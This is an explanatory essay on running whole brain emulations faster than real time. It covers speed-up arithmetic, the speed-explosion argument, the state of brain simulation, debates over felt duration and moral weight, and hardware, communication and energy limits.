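# Running a human-like mind faster than real time: intelligence, output, isolation and danger

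## What does it mean to run a mind faster than real time?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software that would think and act as that person does. Nobody has come close to doing it for a human. The copy, called an "emulation", could think faster than a brain does. On a fast enough computer, it could go through a year of thought in days, or even seconds, of real time.

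Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such minds since the 1980s. They disagree about whether a fast mind would be more intelligent than an ordinary one or would only get more done. It is also unclear how such a mind would be affected by everything around it being so slow, and whether its speed alone would make it a danger to other people. No emulation exists to examine, so the answers have to come from argument, from physics and engineering, and from what people and current AI systems do when they get more time to think.

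### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard description of brain emulation. Technicians scan one brain in fine detail, programmers turn the scan into a software model, and a computer runs the model. If the model is faithful enough, it behaves essentially as the original brain would have.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Laboratories fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope, sharply enough to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. It does not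 show how strongly or quickly each neuron responds to its inputs, so modellers also want recordings of brain activity made while the animal is alive. The finished model also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply sights and sounds and carry out its movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to do this without a theory of how the brain produces thought.

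"Emulation" also has a stricter sense than "simulation". A simulation matches a system's behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

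Whether the plan can work even in principle is disputed. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it, and that the emulation would amount to human-level AI. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus deny that the brain can be emulated, because they hold that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If brains exploit some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. This reply may save the case for artificial minds, but it helps the case for fast ones less, since a device that had to copy the brain's physics might inherit some of the brain's slowness. John Searle and Ned Block object that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence on behaviour alone, which is reasonable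 for questions about output or danger but leaves open what, if anything, the emulation would feel. Sandberg himself, in the later *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, allows that the technology may not be feasible even in theory.

### The speed-up factor

A living brain runs at the speed its chemistry permits. Ions cross membranes and transmitter molecules cross synapses at rates that nobody can turn up very far. In an emulation those rates are numbers in a program. Sandberg and Bostrom write the general form like this:

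x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole system at step t, I is the input from the senses, f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and O is the output, such as speech or movement. The letter t only counts steps. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, ten thousand steps make up one second of thought, whether the computer takes an hour or a thousandth of a second to run them. The same inputs produce the same states in the same order. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original "possibly with a speed difference".

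The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds of human-pace thinking the mind does in one second of outside time, as measured by clocks in the physical world. In the example above, a computer that finishes each step in a tenth of a microsecond gives k = 1,000. One that takes a full millisecond per step gives k = 0.1, so the mind runs ten times slower than a brain. Pausing the program gives k = 0. If experience keeps pace with computation, which some would contest, subjective time is outside time multiplied by k. The maximum k depends on the hardware.

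The table is plain arithmetic from that definition.

| Speed-up factor (k) | Outside time needed for one subjective year | Subjective length of one outside second | Subjective length of one outside day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | about 2,700 years |

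The best-known description of life at such speeds is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At k = 10,000, he writes, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Both claims are correct, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds, and a five-hour afternoon would last 5.7 subjective years. His claim that a working day at k = 1,000,000 would hold a millennium of intellectual work is also about right, since eight hours would become about 913 years.

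Bostrom's most vivid example overstates the time involved, though. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind, still at k = 10,000, watches it sink towards the carpet over "several hours". An object that falls from height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A one-metre drop therefore takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to start nearly six metres up, or k would have to be about 24,000. The error doesn't affect Bostrom's point, because the cup would still move only about a fifth of a millimetre per subjective second on average, which would look like very little movement to a human eye.

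### Three cases

The outside world enters the formula only through the input I. Much depends on where that input comes from and who else is running at the same speed.

- **The mind alone.** The emulation speeds up and nothing else does. It sees the physical world through cameras and talks to ordinary people. At k = 1,000, a friend who pauses for two seconds before answering keeps it waiting for 33 minutes. Bostrom's teacup belongs here.
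- **The mind in a matched environment.** Programmers also simulate a body and surroundings, and run them at the same k as the mind. A cup that slips from a table in this simulated room hits the floor in under half a subjective second, as it would for anyone. Only contact with the outside is slow: a letter that gets its answer the next day has taken 2.7 subjective years at k = 1,000.
- **The group.** Many minds run at the same k, so they can talk, teach and quarrel with one another at a normal pace, probably in a matched environment that they share. They still wait on the physical world and on everybody who lives at ordinary speed. If their speeds differ, part of the problem returns, because a mind at k = 10,000 would find a colleague at k = 1,000 ten times too slow.

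An argument that works for one of these can fail for another. A person who would find the first unbearable might hardly notice the third.

### The speed explosion

Solomonoff took fast minds seriously before Bostrom did. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he listed milestones for AI, ending with machines far more capable than a single human, and tried to date them. Chalmers credits him with the argument for what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". It starts from the observation that computers double in speed at regular intervals. Once the engineers who design the computers are programs running on those computers, each hardware improvement also speeds up the engineers, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

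Eliezer Yudkowsky put numbers to this in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. Say that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own subjective time. Human-level designers at k = 1 need two outside years for the first doubling. They then run at k = 2 and need one year for the second, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the number of doublings has no limit. The shape of the curve is strange. After ten doublings k is about 1,000 and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, k has passed a million with two minutes to go.

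Chalmers says that the laws of physics would stop the process before speed became infinite, but that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit. A weaker point in the argument is that the sum stays finite only if every part of the design cycle shrinks along with the thinking. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes one month of outside time to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Then no doubling can take less than a month, and the explosion turns into steady exponential growth. That would still be extraordinarily fast by any historical standard, but speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

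The argument has held up better than the predicted dates. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. His article is now labelled "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate or the reasoning from hardware trends behind it. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was software, so extrapolating chip speeds would be of little help in predicting when AI would arrive.

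The novelist Vernor Vinge had meanwhile popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that minds more intelligent than humans would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He said he would be surprised if the first of them came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument is mainly about intelligence, with speed as a consequence. Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, could happen without a speed explosion, and that the reverse is also possible. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that making a mind faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent.

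### Where brain emulation stands

Existing brain models on a human scale run slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, which Lu and colleagues ran on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a brain, which puts k at roughly 0.01. A person running at that speed would need at least 65 years of outside time to live through one year. A model of the human cerebellum on Japan's K supercomputer ran 578 times slower than real time. Neither model emulates a particular person. Lu and colleagues used a simplified equation for each cell and estimated the wiring from brain scans made up of three-millimetre blocks, each containing a very large number of neurons.

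Faithful models exist, if at all, only for very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring some ten times, yet they still have no recording that covers 90 per cent of its neurons at once. Modelling has gone further with the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model directly from the fly's connectome, adjusted a single number to fit, and got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, unlike a living fly's, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that shift a brain from one state to another. Zanichelli and colleagues graded models like these on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all ten.

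Mammals are much harder. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring map is one cubic millimetre, out of more than 400. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. The second figure may already be too high, because newer tracing software makes far fewer errors. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. When it was released, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Scanning the rest of a human brain within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

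Money would not remove every obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. Modellers would then have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Researchers hope to learn how from worms, fish and flies, where they can check their answers.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human brain would take "a few decades". These are guesses by people in the field. One of the institute's researchers also co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two publications should not count as independent opinions.

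Emulation is also only one way to get a digital mind. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle. The median probability that they would exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

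Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important. That is a fair concern, but a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which they cite, also put the chance at 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. If they are right, the first mind to run faster than a human brain may not be a brain simulation.

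## Would a faster mind live through more time, and would that time count?

A mind running k times faster than a human gets through k hours of human-pace thinking in each outside hour. It does not follow that the mind would experience all of that thinking as time lived, or that anyone should care about the total.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) assume that a faster mind would live through more time. They write that if an emulation can have experiences at all, one running 1,000 times faster than real time will see the world slowed by a factor of 1,000 and live through 1,000 times as much in each outside second. They distinguish this from the ordinary ways people misjudge time. Someone on cocaine may feel that the evening has lasted for ages, but the drug probably does little to the speed of their neurons. An emulation on a faster computer would go through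 more mental activity per second.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. Experience depends on computation. Any machine that runs the right program has the experiences that go with it.
2. A faster run goes through the same states in the same order.
3. How long an experience feels depends on how many of those states the mind goes through, whatever the clock on the wall shows.

If all three premises hold, a mind running at speed k has k times as much experience per outside second as a brain does. Premise 2 follows from what a program is. Searle and Block would reject premise 1, and if they are right, the mind has no experience at any speed. Most of the recent philosophical work concerns premise 3.

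That premise works only if the states we count are states of the brain activity that the computer's steps represent, rather than the steps themselves. A programmer can halve the length of each step and double the number of steps without changing the emulated person's life.

### What makes an hour feel like an hour

Felt duration is different from belief about duration. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, describes a woman who is in pain for six minutes but believes, at the time and afterwards, that it lasted five. Her mistake makes her no better off. There is some evidence for this distinction from experiments with sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's reports of time dragging or flying were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound had lasted.

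A fast mind wouldn't necessarily feel that time was dragging. Mogensen points out that each creature's normal pace of perception presumably seems neither fast nor slow to that creature. He therefore compares minds indirectly, by identifying what changes in a person when time seems to slow down and then asking whether the fast mind has more of that all the time.

One possibility is that felt duration depends on how fast a person thinks relative to events. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips hold a cognitivist theory of felt duration, in which people are aware of how much they think during an event, and the event feels long if they think more than usual. This fits reports from accidents. In one set of interviews, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, and most survivors said that their thoughts had speeded up.

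For an emulation, the theory gives different results in different surroundings. A mind alone at k = 1,000, watching a physical teacup fall, does a thousand times the usual amount of thinking during the fall, so the fall feels very long. In a matched environment, the mind runs just as fast, but the simulated cup is sped up by the same factor, so nothing feels unusual. Mogensen also doubts that "amount of thought" has natural units, which is a serious problem for comparing a person with a hummingbird but matters much less for comparing an emulation with a slower copy of itself. The two copies have the same thoughts in the same order, so the ratio is k.

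Another candidate is the number of separate moments, or frames, in an experience. Carla Merino-Rajme argues in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014) that experience comes in discrete units that each feel equally long, so an event feels longer the more units it fills. Mogensen cites a vision experiment that supports the idea of frames. Viewers saw a stream of lines shift sideways, and two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds. When three shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were closer together. Apparently the brain combines what it sees over a window of about 450 milliseconds, then starts a new window. A person gets through roughly two such windows per second, while an emulation at k = 1,000 would get through about 2,200.

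In *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee rejects both approaches because he thinks a stretch of experience has no built-in felt length. In his view, people have only an impression, looking back, of how long something took, and that impression belongs to the later moment.

Lee's reason is that experience is a series of complete snapshots, each representing a passage of time, and nothing beyond the snapshots measures the series as a whole. When someone hears one note follow another, he argues, the brain first collects the whole sequence and then represents it all at once. Lee imagines two subjects, Quickly and Slowly, for whom time passes at different rates. Both have five minutes of equally intense pain. Slowly may have more thoughts during those minutes and may remember the pain as longer, but every moment of one pain matches a moment of the other, so on Lee's view the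 pains themselves don't differ.

Lee admits that this has unwelcome consequences. By the same reasoning, five minutes of constant pain is no different, as an experience, from fifteen. It also makes the length of a pain depend on a later impression, yet few people would be comforted to hear that a doctor will make a long agony seem short afterwards. Lee accepts these results because he finds the snapshot view convincing, and he leaves most of its defence to other papers. On the main rival view, an experience of a melody is spread out in time and has earlier and later parts, so it could have a felt length.

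If Lee is right, there is no fact of the matter about whether an outside hour feels exactly 1,000 times as long at k = 1,000. The emulation would still have 1,000 hours' worth of thoughts in that hour, and would remember it as lasting about six weeks.

### Falling people and flickering lights

Nobody can speed up a human brain to check, but experimenters can study cases where time seems to slow down and see what else changes.

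In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) dropped volunteers backwards from a tower into a net, a free fall of 31 metres that took 2.49 seconds. Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated between a number and its negative image. If the alternation is fast enough, the two images blur into a blank. The experimenters set it slightly too fast for that volunteer to read, so that the number would become legible if the eye and brain began working in finer time steps.

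Seven of the volunteers replayed the fall in their minds and timed it with a stopwatch, first after watching someone else fall and again after their own. The average rose from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds, so their own fall seemed 36 per cent longer. If their vision had sped up by the same amount, they should have read about 79 per cent of the digits, but they did no better than people who took the test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear makes people form richer memories, which they later mistake for a longer event.

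The duration result is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on seven people and the 36 per cent figure compares two guesses. The volunteers overestimated the true duration of their own fall by only 19 per cent. Other findings on emotion and time are mixed. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review, reports that novice skydivers who were more afraid remembered a longer jump and those who were more excited remembered a shorter one, but *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the result in its title.

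The visual result is good evidence against the idea that a frightened person sees like a high-speed camera. It doesn't refute Arstila and Phillips, who never predicted sharper vision. According to Buckley's *Slow time perception can be learned* (2014), they reject the explanation from memory and think the brain processes what it takes in faster during an emergency. The wrist display couldn't test whether processing speeds up in this way.

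The experiment shows that a person can sincerely report that something took ages when their vision has not sped up at all. An emulation's report that it had lived through six weeks would therefore not be enough to establish that it had. Someone checking the claim would also have to look at what the program did.

The speed of vision varies more among animals than among frightened people. A flickering light looks steady above a certain rate, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, which is about 60 flashes per second for humans. In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Schukraft (2020) collected values for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to about 200 flashes per second. The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, reaches 146. If this frequency measured the rate of experience,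 the bird would experience nearly two and a half times as much as a person each second.

Schukraft gave only a 40 per cent chance that, under ideal conditions, the flicker-fusion threshold even roughly tracks the experience of time. The limited experimental evidence suggests that the threshold does not track differences in estimates of duration, even where those differences plausibly come from the experience of time. Some species may also have evolved faster vision for reasons unrelated to how they experience time, and apparently similar animals can have very different thresholds. Lee adds that human hearing can separate events far more finely than vision can, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Haarlem's doctoral thesis found that thresholds vary substantially between healthy people and stay stable within each person, but few would conclude that people with higher thresholds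 experience more time each day.

Schukraft was less confident in this measure than in the general claim that animals experience time at different rates. In a companion report, *The subjective experience of time*, he estimated about a 70 per cent chance that such differences exist and matter morally, based on behaviour and neurology as well as eyesight.

None of this tests premise 3 directly. In a falling person or a flycatcher, some processes may run faster while others stay the same. In an emulation, perception, thought, memory and any internal clock all speed up by the same factor. Evidence that these can vary independently in brains is a reason not to use any one of them to measure lived time across species. It has little bearing on emulations, where most of the candidate measures give the same answer, k, because everything speeds up together.

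### An hour of pain at k = 1,000

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose an ethical rule, the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Where the length of an experience matters in its own right, they write, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They acknowledge that they give no argument for the principle. One of their examples is an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four outside years would be 4,000 subjective years, and four subjective years would take 35 hours of outside time.

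If the emulation is in steady pain for one outside hour, it suffers for 1,000 hours of subjective time. According to the Principle, a doctor who has to choose between it and a human patient in equally intense pain should treat the emulation first, because each minute of delay adds nearly 17 subjective hours of pain. If clock time is what counts, a minute's delay is equally bad for both patients and neither has the better claim.

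Suppose instead that the pain lasts one subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds in the outside world. On the Principle, this is as bad as an hour of such pain for anyone. Measured by clock time, it is a few seconds of pain, although the emulation had time to beg for help, give up hope and begin to wonder whether it would ever end.

Mogensen thinks that people are too confident in the Principle. He takes the best theories of felt duration and asks whether what each one describes is worth caring about. If felt duration is the speed of thought relative to outside events, he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer thinks faster during it. He grants that thoughts can make pain worse by drawing attention to it or adding dread. This concession matters at k = 1,000, where an hour leaves room for six weeks of dread. But Mogensen would count that as greater intensity, and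 his question is only about duration.

If felt duration is the number of frames in an experience, he asks, why should it matter how finely the experience is divided? A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames to count. If each unbroken stretch counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

Mogensen considers two ways to defend the view that frames matter. One assumes that a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain flickers between 2 and 8. A mind that blurs the two feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25, while a mind that registers both has an average badness of 34. But this argument doesn't apply to a pain that never varies. It also wouldn't make pain worse for an emulation with a simulated body, which would sample its pain no more finely, relative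 to the pain's changes, than a person does.

His other suggestion is that experience comes in brief bursts with unnoticed gaps between them. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, packing the bursts closer together can increase the total by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. For that factor to reach 1,000, the gaps in ordinary life would have to be 999 times as long as the bursts, so people would be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking day. This also assumes that the bursts keep their length. In an emulation they would presumably shrink along with the gaps, so pain would fill the same share of each hour and the factor would be exactly 1. In any case, as Mogensen says, this account measures pain by clock time.

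### The same life at two speeds

Many people answer these arguments with a thought experiment, which Mogensen sets out in detail. Tiny probes record everything that Simone's nervous system does from birth to death. Programmers then use the recording to run her life on a computer, once over several decades and once in under an hour. Both copies have the same experiences, and neither can tell which run she is in. According to this reply, the two lives must contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain. If so, clock time can't be the right measure of either.

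Mogensen denies that lives which feel the same from the inside must be equally good or bad. To call two experiences indistinguishable, one has to pair up their moments. Pairing them by clock time or by subjective time assumes in advance that the chosen kind of time is the one that matters. But if any pairing is allowed, a longer pain can count as indistinguishable from a shorter one, even though it is surely worse. Suppose two minds with no memory feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. If each moment t of the first is paired with the moment 2t of the second, nothing distinguishes the two experiences.

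Two seconds of pain are surely worse than one if both minds work at the same pace, because the mind in pain for longer then goes through twice as much pain processing. But if that mind is the other one run at half speed, whether two seconds are worse than one is the question in dispute, so the example can't settle it.

Another argument for Simone's side is that both runs perform the same computation, and the standard mathematical model of computation doesn't specify how long each step takes. Mogensen answers that this is a known gap in the model. Real thinking takes time, so a description that leaves time out is probably incomplete.

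Mogensen has discussed the question with critics in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. There he responds to Schukraft, who argues that what matters about an electric shock is how strong it feels, whatever the voltage, so perhaps what matters about its length is how long it feels. Mogensen replies that voltage corresponds to the length of the shock, and felt strength to the length of the sensation, which a clock can measure.

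A reader of the summary made a more technical objection. Lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it; it only lengthens the wait before the next burst of activity. If nothing is felt during the waits, a slow run contains the same pain as a fast one, with longer pauses. This would reach the same conclusion as the Principle while still measuring pain in objective time. But it only works for speed-ups that come from shorter waits, because a chip with faster signals would shorten the bursts themselves.

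Measuring by clock time also gives an awkward result at low speeds. If an emulation runs at k = 0.001, one subjective hour of pain takes six weeks. By the clock, this is a thousand times worse than the same hour at human speed, though the emulation has the same thoughts and ends up with the same memories. Pausing the program altogether would presumably stop the pain. Anyone who counts by the clock therefore has to explain how slowly a program can run before its clock time no longer counts.

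The Principle's implications are more believable for copies of one mind. Mogensen is right that nobody has explained why, but he says he can't prove that no explanation exists. His doubts are much stronger when the minds differ in kind, as a bird's and a person's do. For animals, he puts the chance of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience at 10 to 30 per cent, compared with Schukraft's 70, and calls his own figure unstable. He thinks the rates may well differ but doubts that the difference matters morally.

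### Counting digital welfare

The choice of measure can change estimates of digital welfare by as much as the speed-up. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems that show traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Most would be virtual companions, assistants and game characters, so these are not forecasts about emulations.

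Shiller mainly counts individuals by the roles they fill. Speed is not one of the five traits that qualify a system, so a companion that thinks a thousand times faster than its owner still counts as one companion. He notes that one could instead measure the amount of computation or welfare, and that these may not match the number of individuals.

If a million conscious emulations ran for a year at k = 1,000, they would have a million years of experience between them by the clock and a billion by subjective time. Caviola and Saad asked their experts when digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Someone who accepts the Principle could say that these million emulations had matched it, while someone who counts by the clock would require a thousand times as many. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could one day account for the vast majority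 of all welfare, partly because they could run at high speed. Mogensen's conclusion would greatly weaken that reason, though they have others.

The choice of measure also affects how best to use a computer. Suppose a data centre can run either one happy emulation at k = 1,000 or a thousand of them at k = 1, which takes about the same number of calculations per second. The total happiness is equal if measured in subjective time, but the thousand slow minds have a thousand times as much if it is measured in clock time. A million minds at k = 0.001 would have even more by the clock, if the centre had enough memory to store them. Measuring by the clock therefore implies that the best way to increase happiness is to run everyone as slowly as memory allows, which would be strange.

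Even someone who doubts the Principle will give fast minds a great deal of weight if they average over moral theories. Suppose they give the Principle a 10 per cent chance of being true and the view that clock time is what counts 90 per cent, and that both views put the same value on an hour at human speed. At k = 1,000, the expected weight of an outside hour is then 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 human hours. Some philosophers would object to this kind of averaging because the result depends so heavily on the theory that gives the biggest numbers.

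## How fast could a human-like mind run?

Neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times per second, while the clock in a modern graphics processor ticks about a billion times per second. The processor's rate is at least 10 million times higher, and people sometimes take this ratio as how much faster than a human a digital mind could think.

The ratio is not k, though, because a computer needs many ticks to simulate a neuron firing once. It has to fetch the neuron's state from memory, add up the signals from other cells, work out the new voltage and, if the neuron fires, pass the pulse (a "spike") on to thousands of others. An estimate of k has to include all of those ticks and the time spent waiting between them.

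### Hanson's million

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". He estimates their top speed in the chapter *Scales*. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program could work out one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those cycles, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, and k would be about a million.

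Comparing signal speeds gives a similar estimate. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. If signal delay were the only limit, a brain-sized machine could run at least a million times faster than a brain, and a smaller machine could run faster still.

Hanson only supposes that 10,000 cycles are enough, on the grounds that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. His cycle time is also that of the fastest circuits known. On a processor running at a billion cycles per second, 10,000 cycles would give k = 2,000. And 10,000 cycles is not many for this task. Simulations of the cortex usually update every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so 20 milliseconds take at least 200 updates, which leaves at most 50 cycles for each. A single read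 from the nearest cache on Nvidia's A100 graphics processor takes about 30 cycles (Erdil 2024, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*). A chip built specially for emulation might do better, but nobody has shown that one could emulate 20 milliseconds of brain time in 10,000 cycles.

### The price of speed

The brain's neurons all work at once, so a designer can speed up an emulation by giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate. Ten times as many processors would give ten times the speed at ten times the cost. Hanson uses the term "top cheap speed" for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Beyond it, each further gain costs more than the one before. In a blog post, *The Ghosts Of Em*, he puts the top cheap speed at a million times human speed and expects most emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

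At the slow end, memory sets a floor. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to hold their brains. The cost of running an emulation for one outside hour is therefore roughly

C(k) = P·k + M,

where P is the cost of computing at human speed and M is the cost of memory. Halving k nearly halves the bill while P·k is much larger than M. Once k falls below M/P, most of the money goes on memory, and slowing down further saves very little.

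Hanson uses current prices to estimate this floor, and his middle estimate is one ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. He thinks the ratio may last because the prices of computing and memory have fallen at similar rates. An emulation that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year.

### Moving the data

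In practice, even small brain models do not reliably run faster on more processors. Laboratories test their machines on a standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. It has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain, and 300 million synapses. Each neuron follows a very simple equation.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. The fastest run of 2018 reached k = 0.54. A year later one machine ran the model in real time, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips reached k = 20. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the present record, k = 22.7, on four Graphcore processors, which keep memory right beside each computing core. On eight processors, the same model reached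 at most k = 15.6. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, so halving that work per processor saved less time than the extra communication added.

The field's next goal is k = 100. At that speed, a machine has one microsecond to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. A message between two computers takes about half a microsecond on a modern link and 5 microseconds on an older one, so communication alone could use up that microsecond. Senk and colleagues think specialised designs could reach k = 100 on this model if manufacturers built them with newer chip technology. They doubt that ordinary processors will reach even k = 10 without much better algorithms.

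At k = 1,000,000, each step would last 0.1 nanoseconds, a tenth of one clock cycle on a one-gigahertz processor. No program that works through these steps on an ordinary chip could keep up.

Analogue hardware avoids the steps. In the BrainScaleS machines, each neuron is a small circuit whose voltage follows the same kind of equation as a cell's, only much faster. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) gives a speed-up of 10,000 for the first version, and *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives 1,000 for its successor. But the networks are tiny. One of the newer chips holds 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. The simplified model of a whole human brain that Lu and colleagues ran at k = 0.01 has 47.8 trillion synapses, according to *CerebroSim* (2026). With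 the same number of synapses per chip, it would need about 365 million chips, all exchanging spikes at high speed.

Traffic grows with k. One rough estimate puts the flow between brain regions at 100 gigabits per second, which becomes 100 terabits at k = 1,000 and 100 petabits at k = 1,000,000. This estimate may be too low if it counts one bit per spike, because digital machines commonly send the number of the neuron that fired, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains.

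### Heat

A human brain uses about 20 watts. An equally efficient computer would need 20 kilowatts to run a human-like mind at 1,000 times real time, and 20 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply, to run it at 1,000,000 times real time.

Present machines are far less efficient than that. In the record run, delivering one spike to one synapse took about 13 billionths of a joule. Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 quadrillionths of a joule for the brain, so the machine used between 17,000 and 690,000 times as much.

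These figures allow a rough estimate of the power a whole brain would need. Suppose the neurons in the human-scale model fired as often as those in the cortex model, about 3.2 times per second, and each delivery used the same 13 billionths of a joule. The simulation would draw 2 megawatts at k = 1 and 2 gigawatts at k = 1,000, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. At k = 1,000,000 it would draw 2 terawatts, roughly half of the world's electricity. The figures for today's hardware would probably be higher, because the measurement covers only the processors and because a larger machine would use more energy to send spikes over longer distances.

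One reader who commented on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that high speeds are likely because silicon can tolerate 100,000 times the power density of a brain. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. But the extra power would give a matching increase in speed only if silicon did as much thinking per joule as a brain. At present efficiency, a brain-sized block of chips running as hot as a desktop processor would use about a megawatt and, by the estimate above, run slightly slower than real time.

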